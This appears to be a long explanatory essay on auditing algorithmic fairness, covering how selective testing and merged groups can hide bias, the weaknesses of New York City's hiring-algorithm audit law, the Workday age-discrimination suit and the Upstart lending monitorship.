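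Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge*, announced with Humane Intelligence for August to October 2026, asked entrants to measure gaps in open map data. The organisers fixed the error measure and the groups for comparison, such as rural and urban areas or tribal and non-tribal land. Each entry received an automatic report on how the gaps varied across those groups, but the report didn't affect the ranking. First prize, for accuracy, was $4,500. The only prize explicitly for looking beyond the organisers' list was $500 for the most important pattern that the automatic report had missed.

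### What the decision-maker still controls

Deleting a feature defeats a bounty, just as it defeats other audits. If the lender erases rent payments, nobody can run the rent rule on the held-out records. A challenger could still submit "approve everyone in B", which would lower the overall error to 25%, but B's error would then stay at 40% if no other feature helps. Globus-Harris and colleagues say that their scheme can't correct for missing features or for data that doesn't represent a group properly. They suggest treating a high error that remains after many challenges as a sign that better data is needed. The warning is useful, but a group that is inherently hard to predict would also trigger it.

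Missing outcomes would also block a real challenge, just as they hamper an audit of redlining, because nobody can prove that the rent rule works on applicants whom the lender has always refused.

Small groups score poorly because the test multiplies the improvement by the group's size. A 20-point improvement for a group that makes up 1% of applicants gives a μΔ of 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, a tenth of the lender's ε. Even if the lender's model were wrong about every member of the group and the challenger's were right about all of them, the score would be only 0.01. Lowering ε to 0.002 would require a thousand times as much data. The judges of Twitter's contest similarly gave more points for harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discourages people from looking for harms to groups such as trans people.

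Challengers can partly get round the problem by combining several small groups into one submission, because g can be any rule. Okoroafor offers another partial remedy, which applies when each person belongs to only a few groups and those groups can be listed in advance. The data needed to protect a 1% group then grows by a factor of about 100, compared with 10,000 under his general method. But listing the groups in advance limits outsiders' freedom to name them, which is part of the purpose of an open challenge.

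The decision-maker also chooses the loss. If a default counts four times as much as a lost customer, and all the rent rule's errors are defaults, the value of the rent-rule submission falls from 0.24 to 0.015 (on a scale where a default has a loss of 1). *Panprediction* (2025) describes predictions that an analyst can convert into good decisions for many losses and groups. This would make the choice of loss less important, though someone would still have to decide which losses to include.

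Finally, the company usually decides who can enter, and it holds the records that settle every dispute. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop where critics saw a conflict of interest in companies running their own bounties and wanted the affected communities to own them. If the communities don't own them, an independent body could hold the test records and set ε, the loss and the entry rules before the contest opens. It could also publish the group named in every rejected submission, to show whom the challengers had tried to help, and pay for well-documented complaints from people who can't build a model, leaving the search for h to someone else.

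## One model, 28 fairness evaluations: an experiment in selective testing

A company that tests its own model can try several versions of the test before publishing one. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) evaluated each of many models in 28 ways without changing its predictions. Almost all the models looked nearly perfectly fair in one evaluation and almost completely unfair in another.

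### The insurance experiment

The models used US census records to predict whether people under 65 who earned less than $30,000 a year had public health insurance, such as Medicaid. Simson and colleagues listed nine decisions that a developer has to make, such as whether the model may use race, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction. They built a model for every combination of choices, 61,440 in all. This method, called multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers introduced it after many published findings had failed to replicate.

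Their fairness measure was the equalized odds difference, which uses two rates for each racial group. The true positive rate is the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies as insured. The false positive rate is the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labels as insured. The score is the largest gap between any two groups in either rate:

max over groups a and b of max(|TPR_a − TPR_b|, |FPR_a − FPR_b|).

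The score is 0 when both rates are the same for every group, and 1 when either rate is 0% for one group and 100% for another.

The 28 evaluations are all the combinations of these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to group people by race | Nine separate categories, or white people against everyone else |
| What to do with groups that the developer dropped from the training data | Keep them in the test data, or drop them there too |
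| Whom to test | Everyone, the largest region, the region with the largest share of the privileged group, Los Angeles, San Francisco, people with no military service, or US citizens |

For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues examined one model whose scores varied by a typical amount. When they tested everyone and kept all nine categories separate, it scored 0.638, meaning two racial groups differed by about 64 percentage points in one of the rates. Under another evaluation, the same model scored 0. A model with more variable scores went from 1.000 to 0.

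These figures probably reflect how fragile the score is more than how unfair the models were. Nine categories give 36 pairs of groups, and the score depends only on the worst pair. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the records. If a test set contains two insured people from a group, the group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a score near 1 may depend on a handful of people. An exact zero is suspicious too, because two large groups rarely have identical rates unless the model makes the same prediction for everyone.

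This explanation also fits Simson and colleagues' finding that, of the nine decisions about building the model, how to divide the records between training and testing had the most influence on fairness scores, accounting for 37.5% of their variation. They repeated that part of the study with five new random seeds and got very similar results, but the smallest groups would have been tiny each time. A dishonest company can therefore exploit the score's instability, which may also give an honest company an alarming score for a reasonable model.

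### How merging groups hides a gap

An invented example shows the effect of merging without the problem of tiny samples. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 10% for every group, so that only the true positive rates differ:

| Group | Insured people | Correctly identified | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Minority X | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Minority Y | 300 | 210 | 70% |
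| Minority Z | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| X, Y and Z merged | 900 | 630 | 70% |

With the groups separate, the score is 0.60, the gap between X and Z. With the minorities merged, it is 0, because the good results for X cancel out the bad results for Z. Dropping Z lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.10 if the other groups stay separate. But if the minorities are merged, dropping Z raises the score from 0 to 0.06, because the combined rate for X and Y is 76%. A company looking for the best score would therefore have to test combinations of these choices, which takes a computer seconds.

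The company could also test the model only in a county where nobody from Z lives. This has the same effect as dropping Z, but it looks more innocent because developers often have data from only one place, as with the COMPAS records from Broward County.

Merging racial groups into broad categories hides real differences in how well medical risk scores perform. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Patients could describe their race broadly, such as "Asian", or more specifically, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers used four performance measures to test how well risk scores predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied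 more, on average, among the specific groups within a broad category than among the four broad categories.

For example, the hospital's coding put Brazilian patients under "White", but on one common measure the models did significantly worse for them than for white patients as a whole on all three outcomes. The 820 Brazilians were less than 1% of the white patients, so they barely affected the white average. Part of the gap in performance arises because hospitals admitted Brazilian patients less often, and that measure tends to be lower when an outcome is rarer. But Movva and colleagues also found significant differences between specific groups on a measure that does not depend on how common the outcome is.

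Small samples don't seem to explain the overall pattern, because it remained when the researchers shrank the broad groups to about the size of the specific ones. The study covers only one hospital, so the gaps for particular groups may differ elsewhere.

Research on PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate the risk of heart disease, is consistent with this. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* reports a calibration slope of 0.84 for Asian patients as a whole, but 0.73 for Chinese patients and 0.99 for Asian Indian patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, and lower values here indicate overestimated risk. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* found notable differences in calibration between Asian adults and Pacific Islanders, two groups that federal datasets have traditionally combined.

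Testers can have good reasons to merge or drop groups. If Z had only five insured people and the model identified one of them, Z's rate would still be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to 72%. Publishing results for so few people could also expose their private information. Some rules, such as New York City's hiring-algorithm law, allow testers to leave out small groups. But testers who merge Z with other groups because it is small should say so and report the number of people in each group. Otherwise readers may take the merged score as evidence that the model treats Z well.

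### Merging outcomes

An analyst can merge outcomes as well as people. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, tested models that choose among three outcomes. Most fairness measures assume two, so analysts often set one outcome against the other two combined. In one test, a model sorted people into "high income", "low income with high education" and "low income with low education". These are the largest gaps between men and women in the share of people the model put in each category:

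| Outcome set against the other two | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 0.05 |
| High income | 0.27 |
| Low income, high education | 0.32 |

A company that reported only the top row would seem to have almost no gap. Across their experiments, Grazioso and colleagues found that merging outcomes usually understated disparities, by up to 0.40, but sometimes overstated them. They note that the EU's AI Act does not specify how to measure bias, so a provider could formally meet its duty to examine the data by using a two-outcome test. They suggest that providers document their choice of measure.

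### Choosing the attribute or the measure

Meding and Hagendorff based their idea of fairness hacking on p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. To show how chance alone can create apparent bias, they invented 100 people and gave each 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. A model that was right 75% of the time and had no built-in bias still seemed biased on some attributes. A critic could pick one of these to attack a fair model, and a company could defend an unfair model by picking an attribute on which it seems unbiased.

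The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion. Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 fairness measures for race in the medical expenditure data. Eight pointed to bias against black people and four to bias against white people. For widowhood, two measures pointed to bias against widowed people and ten to bias against everyone else. Unlike a chance finding, this disagreement does not go away with more data, because the measures define fairness differently. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of such disagreement and applies it to face recognition. Its test images have no demographic labels, so it uses stand-in groups, and its results describe how the measures behave rather than bias against real groups.

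The usual correction for many comparisons changes the verdict on some measures but not others. These are the gaps for race in the medical expenditure data, in percentage points:

| Measure | Gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Statistical parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

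After correction, only the gap in statistical parity, or the rate of positive predictions, remains significant. (The paper's text names the error rate instead, but the intervals in its table contradict this.)

A company usually wants a result that isn't significant, and it can exploit the wider intervals to get one by padding its list with irrelevant attributes. The stronger the evidence of a gap, the more attributes it needs. The ordinary interval for equal opportunity barely excludes zero, so adding one more attribute to race would have been enough to hide that gap. Hiding the error-rate gap would take about 70 attributes, and the statistical parity gap would take tens of thousands.

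Padding is less effective when the test set is larger. Correcting for 134 comparisons makes the intervals about 1.8 times as wide, but an auditor with 3.3 times as many records could restore their original width. A company that wants to avoid a significant finding therefore has a reason to keep its test set small. "No significant difference" means little unless the company also publishes the interval. Here, the corrected interval for equal opportunity includes a gap of 33 points.

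### Searching for a model that passes

In the insurance experiment, the evaluation changed while each model stayed the same. A developer can also keep the evaluation fixed and try many models until one happens to pass. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking. The chosen model looks fair on the test data but may not be fair to the people it is later used on. A developer can do this by accident, even while sincerely searching for the least discriminatory model.

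They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software designed to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They divided the data into training and test records at random, ten times over, and measured the gap each time. These are the results in percentage points:

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the division where logistic regression did best |
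|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair of the four models on average, but in one division it looked the fairest. A lender that reported only that division could present the least fair model as the fairest. The same happened on a German credit dataset, where logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 9.2 points, but only 0.8 points in one division.

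A model can also pass a test in one place and fail in another. When Black and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression in Boston's Suffolk County, the gap was 8.7 points. In a more rural part of Greater Boston it was 30.6 points. A lender that planned to use the model in both areas could get a much better result by testing it only in the city.

These studies show that selective testing is possible, and often easy, but not how often companies do it. Simson and colleagues based their options on common practices in published machine-learning research, and deliberately named no offenders. The other researchers ran their own demonstrations on public data. Selective testing would be hard to measure by surveying companies, because unreported unfavourable tests leave no public trace. Since the rate of abuse is unknown, the case for safeguards depends on how easy the practice is and how much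 harm it could hide.

### Fixing the test in advance

Meding and Hagendorff want developers to justify their choice of fairness measure and attributes in advance. In the long run, they favour registering the plan publicly, as many scientists do before an experiment. Under such a plan, a company could not merge the minorities after seeing the result for Z.

Registration works best when the data doesn't exist yet. A company that already has the test records can run all 28 evaluations privately and then register the most flattering one. Black and colleagues acknowledge that registration has important limits outside experiments but still consider it useful. They also want companies to record every analysis they ran before choosing a model. A log would help if software created it automatically, but a log kept by hand is easy to edit.

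Choosing a test early doesn't make it a good one either. A company could openly commit to comparing white people with everyone else, follow that plan and still miss the problem with Z. So someone outside the company should be able to comment on the groups before the test begins. A strict plan should also leave room for unexpected findings. Meding and Hagendorff would allow researchers to add attributes later if they label that part of the work exploratory, so that readers treat it with caution.

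### Publishing every evaluation

Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the full set of scores instead of one. This takes little computation for a finished model, because the 28 evaluations use the same predictions and need no new training. They suggest that people with a stake in a system could demand such an analysis. For the model that scored 0.638 and 0, readers would see both scores and could ask which evaluation choices caused the difference.

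But a full set of scores doesn't show which evaluation is right. Averaging the 28 would give an evaluation limited to San Francisco as much weight as one that covers everyone. The company also chooses which evaluations to include, so it could fill the set with lenient ones. Simson and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete and that nobody should use the method to look for the best score.

Meding and Hagendorff are more doubtful about reporting every fairness measure. Some measures are poorly suited to a particular decision, and a long list of contradictory results can make fairness seem like a matter of taste. They would report only measures with a proper justification, but concede that reporting every measure can reveal hidden moral assumptions. If a company reports them all, Meding and Hagendorff want it to explain why it dismissed some of the results.

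As a sensible compromise, the company could name one main evaluation in advance, publish the others beside it and explain any large difference. It could also give an auditor the prediction, outcome and detailed group of every person in the test set. The auditor could then undo the merging of groups and calculate any of the scores, except for people the company had already removed.

### Intervals, effect sizes and the burden of proof

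Confidence intervals would have helped identify many of the extreme scores that depend on a few people. Meding and Hagendorff found that none of the standard fairness software packages calculated them by default. They also want analysts to consider the size of a gap, because in a very large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. To prevent d-hacking, Black and colleagues recommend repeating the test over many divisions of the data, as developers already do for accuracy. This would have shown that the lender's 6.7-point result was lucky.

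Intervals help less if the rules treat every unproven gap as no gap. Black and colleagues point out that US courts have mostly used statistical tests to screen the claims of people who allege discrimination. They argue that companies should face similar scrutiny when they claim their models are fair. For example, a company could be required to show that the whole interval lies below an agreed limit. With a limit of 10 points, all three racial gaps in the medical expenditure data would fail, even with the ordinary intervals. Padding the list of attributes would then make the test harder to pass, because it would widen the intervals.

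Such a rule would be harsh on companies with few customers from a small group, since a sample of five people is too small to show that a gap is below 10 points. Recording the result as unknown would be fairer than counting it as a pass or a failure. A regulator could also pool records from several companies to get a more reliable answer.

Black and colleagues also propose that regulators test models on hypothetical applicants the developer has never seen, much as regulators test banks against imaginary crises. A developer can't easily tailor a model to a secret test but can learn from repeated attempts, so they recommend changing the test set regularly or using several. The regulator would also have to include enough people from groups like Z and report results for those groups separately.

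## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: which groups must be tested

A legislature can prevent companies from choosing the groups in a fairness test to suit themselves by specifying the groups in law, as New York City has done for hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has required independent auditors to compare how certain tools treat men and women, people in seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of sex and racial or ethnic category. The audits therefore treat Black women as a separate group, which the court in St. Louis refused to do in 1976. But the law doesn't require tests for age, disability and other traits that discrimination law protects, and auditors may omit the main result for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

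### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates for jobs or promotions with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

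The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can therefore avoid the audit, even if a competitor needs one for the same software.

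The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Audits normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the summary must explain where the data came from.

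### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,010 | 505 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Second | 960 | 432 | 45% | 0.9 |
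| Third | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.6 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The auditor calculates ratios for the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories and their 14 combinations. The categories come from a federal form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. They are broad. "Asian", for example, is a single category, much like the categories that concealed differences in the Boston hospital study.

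Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The department's rules include an invented example in which a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women, a disparity that neither of the broader figures reveals. (Only 12 of the invented applicants are Asian women, so a real auditor would need to treat that figure with caution.)

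The median is a poor cut-off if the employer interviews fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in each group score above the median, so both groups have an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews the top 200 people, and 180 of them come from the first group, the interview rates are 18% and 2%, a ratio of 0.11. The employer could publish the ratios of 1 and still comply with the law.

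### Small groups and people whose group is unknown

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The third group in the table makes up 1.5% of applicants, so the auditor can drop it, which raises the lowest published ratio from 0.6 to 0.9. The summary must still give the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate. A reader who knows how the ratio is calculated can therefore recover it by dividing the group's 30% selection rate by the highest group's 50%. This wouldn't be possible if the company had deleted the group from the test data, as in some of the insurance evaluations.

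The exclusion can decide whether a tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. In another of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's invented examples, the lowest of the 14 combined ratios is 0.789, for Native American women. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could leave them out. Every published ratio would then be above 0.8, and the lowest combined ratio would be 0.806, for black men.

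Small groups do produce unreliable ratios. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. But a percentage of the data is the wrong way to decide which groups are too small. In an audit of a million applicants, a group of 19,000 is below 2%, although its selection rate would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. In the culture-fit example, a group of four people is above 2%, so the auditor has to include it. A minimum number of people would make more sense, as would a confidence interval beside each ratio.

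Dropping a group can also change the other groups' ratios. If the third group's selection rate were 60%, the other two groups' ratios would be 0.83 and 0.75 with it included, and 1 and 0.9 without it. Auditors have not agreed on which groups can serve as the comparison. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

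People whose race or sex is unknown don't count towards any ratio, and the summary only has to say how many there are. The department's example has 250 of them. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range of possible selection rates for a group:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x),

where x is the number of people who might belong to the group. In the example, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 unknown people were black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. That assumption is extreme. But even if only 38 of them were black, in line with the known applicants, the ratio could be as low as 0.77.

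In 83% of the 116 real audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Where the audits reported how many people were missing this data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the proportional one.

### A comparison between groups, not between tools

The city's audit is a parity test that divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group under the same tool. It doesn't compare the tool with a benchmark class of other tools. If a tool's lowest ratio is 0.75, an equally accurate competitor might achieve 0.95, or 0.75 might be the highest that any equally accurate tool could achieve. The audit can't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't address whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, which can decide a case under US discrimination law.

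As with other parity tests, an employer could also improve its results just by selecting fewer people from the groups with higher selection rates. Cutting the first two groups' selection rates to 30% would bring every ratio in the table to 1.

### What employers have published

Few employers seem to have published audits in the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits, so the rate among all employers may be lower.

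These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer needed one. One employer told them it had kept its tools but stopped using them for jobs in New York.

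The audits the study found looked favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Under the 2% rule, auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Employers' choices about what to publish may explain much of this. In *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, some of the auditors interviewed said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These are the recollections of a few people, some of whom sell audits, but they are consistent with employers' incentives. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer, while the city might never notice a missing audit.

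In the larger collection of 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier result but is compatible with it, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if even one is low. All of the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them.

Some audits give little information about the tools. About 16% of the reports used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues found one in which the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores were unrelated to how the tool treats people. Pooled records can also mislead, because readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

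### Enforcement up to late 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When they tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

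Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells the bias audits that the law requires, describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review published audits more closely. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller's staff had identified. Relying on complaints leaves a serious gap in enforcing this law, because job applicants rarely know which software has screened them and so are badly placed to complain.

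In a November 2026 client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department under a commissioner then in his tenth month, with more funding and staff. But the department has many other laws to enforce. When it proposed penalties for hiring tools in 2022, the same notice also covered foie gras and cinema captions. Stricter enforcement also would not change the list of groups, so employers would still not have to test for age or disability.

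### An age claim that the audit would miss

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claims that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled. New York's audit would test for bias by race, but not by age or disability.

The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 a federal court in California gave preliminary approval to a collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the collective. It also opposed wider classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants.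 Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing on breaking up the collective is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

A favourable New York audit would not answer the age claim. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of each are over 40. A tool rejects everyone over 40 and selects half of the remaining applicants, 300 men and 300 women, so both sexes have an impact ratio of 1. If every racial group has the same mix of ages, their impact ratios are also 1. Such a tool is plausible. Wright and colleagues note that in 2023 the federal employment regulator settled a case about a system that automatically rejected all older applicants.

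Workday says in its defence that each customer switches on and configures the features the plaintiffs challenge. If so, one employer's settings might harm older applicants while another's do not, and an audit that pooled both employers' records could hide the difference even if it tested for age bias.

### Should the list be longer?

The law sets a minimum, so auditors may already test for age or disability, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly all tested only the required categories. The researchers want future laws to cover more traits, including age, disability and pregnancy. They also report that Groves and colleagues, who studied the public comments on the city's rules, found that industry lobbying had helped keep such traits out.

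One argument for the short list is that the data already exists, because the city borrowed its categories from a form that employers have to complete. The department also describes its calculations as consistent with federal guidelines. Employers are less likely to know which applicants have a disability, and many applicants would be reluctant to tell them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and reliability among the problems they met even with the present categories. These difficulties are a good reason to expect gaps in the data on disability, but a weaker reason to ignore age, because an auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year and compare the scores without knowing any real applicant's age.

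Statistical noise is a better argument against testing every combination. Adding two age bands and disability status to the 14 existing combinations would produce 56. If these were equal in size, each would hold 1.8% of the applicants, and an auditor could drop all 56 under the 2% rule, however many people applied. But the city could require auditors to test age on its own. Comparing applicants over and under 40 would usually involve two large groups, so the result would be more reliable than many of the ratios auditors publish now.

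Cost is probably a bigger concern for employers than for auditors. Calculating another ratio takes almost no time once the data is available, and the larger expense is legal. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing a low ratio may help to start a discrimination suit, which can cost far more than the city's maximum penalty of $547,500 for a full year of violations. Each trait added to the list would give employers another reason not to publish. A longer list would work better if employers had to file every audit with the city before using a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so the city could see which audits were missing.

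## The Upstart lending dispute: which alternative models count

Since the 1970s, US lending law has included some version of a test that New York's hiring audits omit, which is whether a company could have used a fairer tool that worked as well. One of the few public attempts to apply this test to a real machine-learning model involved Upstart, whose software assesses and prices consumer loans for banks. An independent monitor found a version of Upstart's model that would have approved more black applicants with slightly lower measured accuracy. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much less accurate an alternative could be and still count as working as well. In 2026 the federal government removed the rule that had made this a legal question for most consumer loans.

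### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, sets out the steps of a disparate-impact claim:

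1. The plaintiff shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

In the third step, the alternatives work as a benchmark class, H. A deployed model f fails if H contains a model h for which

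error(h) ≤ error(f) + τ, and approval ratio(h) > approval ratio(f).

The approval ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, and τ is the loss of accuracy that a lender is legally expected to accept. This test compares how often two models approve a group's members, whereas the multi-group guarantee compares how well they predict for the group. The test uses accuracy only to decide which models are eligible.

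Neither courts nor agencies have set a value for τ. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), long used the test of whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor's third report, lists other wordings. Federal examiners looked for an alternative that was "approximately equally effective". Some courts have dropped "approximately", though one explained that "equally effective" meant comparable rather than identical.

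### Many models with similar accuracy

Step three matters because a lender can usually build many models that predict about equally well but approve different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that some of these models will have more disparate impact than others. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Error | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Approval ratio |
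|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 14.0% | 72% | 88% | 0.82 |
| Same features and model type, after a longer search | 14.0% | 74% | 87% | 0.85 |
| Same model type, with one feature dropped | 14.4% | 78% | 86% | 0.91 |
| Same features, different model type | 15.5% | 84% | 87% | 0.97 |
| Rent payments added | 13.8% | 80% | 86% | 0.93 |

If the lender accepts no loss of accuracy and considers only its existing features and model type, the best model it can find has a ratio of 0.85, and finding it requires a longer search. If the lender accepts a loss of half a point, it can use the model with a ratio of 0.91. If it accepts a loss of two points and is willing to change model types, it can raise the ratio to 0.97. Adding rent payments improves both accuracy and the ratio, but a lender that searches only the data it already holds will not find this improvement.

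Most searches adjust one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a vertical search and also proposes a horizontal search, which compares different types of model. Its case study is mortgage lending.

### How the monitorship arose

Upstart launched its platform in 2014, saying that unconventional data, including education, would help it approve people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges whose students are mainly black or Hispanic. Upstart disputed the findings. Senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, also raised concerns.

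That December the three organisations agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for less discriminatory practices that would maintain the model's predictiveness. A day earlier, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, had issued a letter to Upstart on the condition that the company test its model by group and research less discriminatory versions.

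Upstart changed how its model used education before the monitor began testing. It had grouped colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores and switched to graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority racial group. If a college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treated them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results don't show whether the original one discriminated or how much the changes helped.

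### Which applicants and groups the monitor tested

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders usually don't know applicants' race. For their second report, in 2021, Relman Colfax used estimates of race that Upstart supplied, based on each person's surname and where they lived. Someone with a 50% chance of being black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. If black applicants are approved less often than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, this method understates the gap, because it divides both between the groups in the same proportions.

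The monitor inferred sex from first names and took age from dates of birth, comparing people aged 62 or over with younger people. It left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. The monitor published separate results for race, sex and age, so the results could miss a disparity confined to black women.

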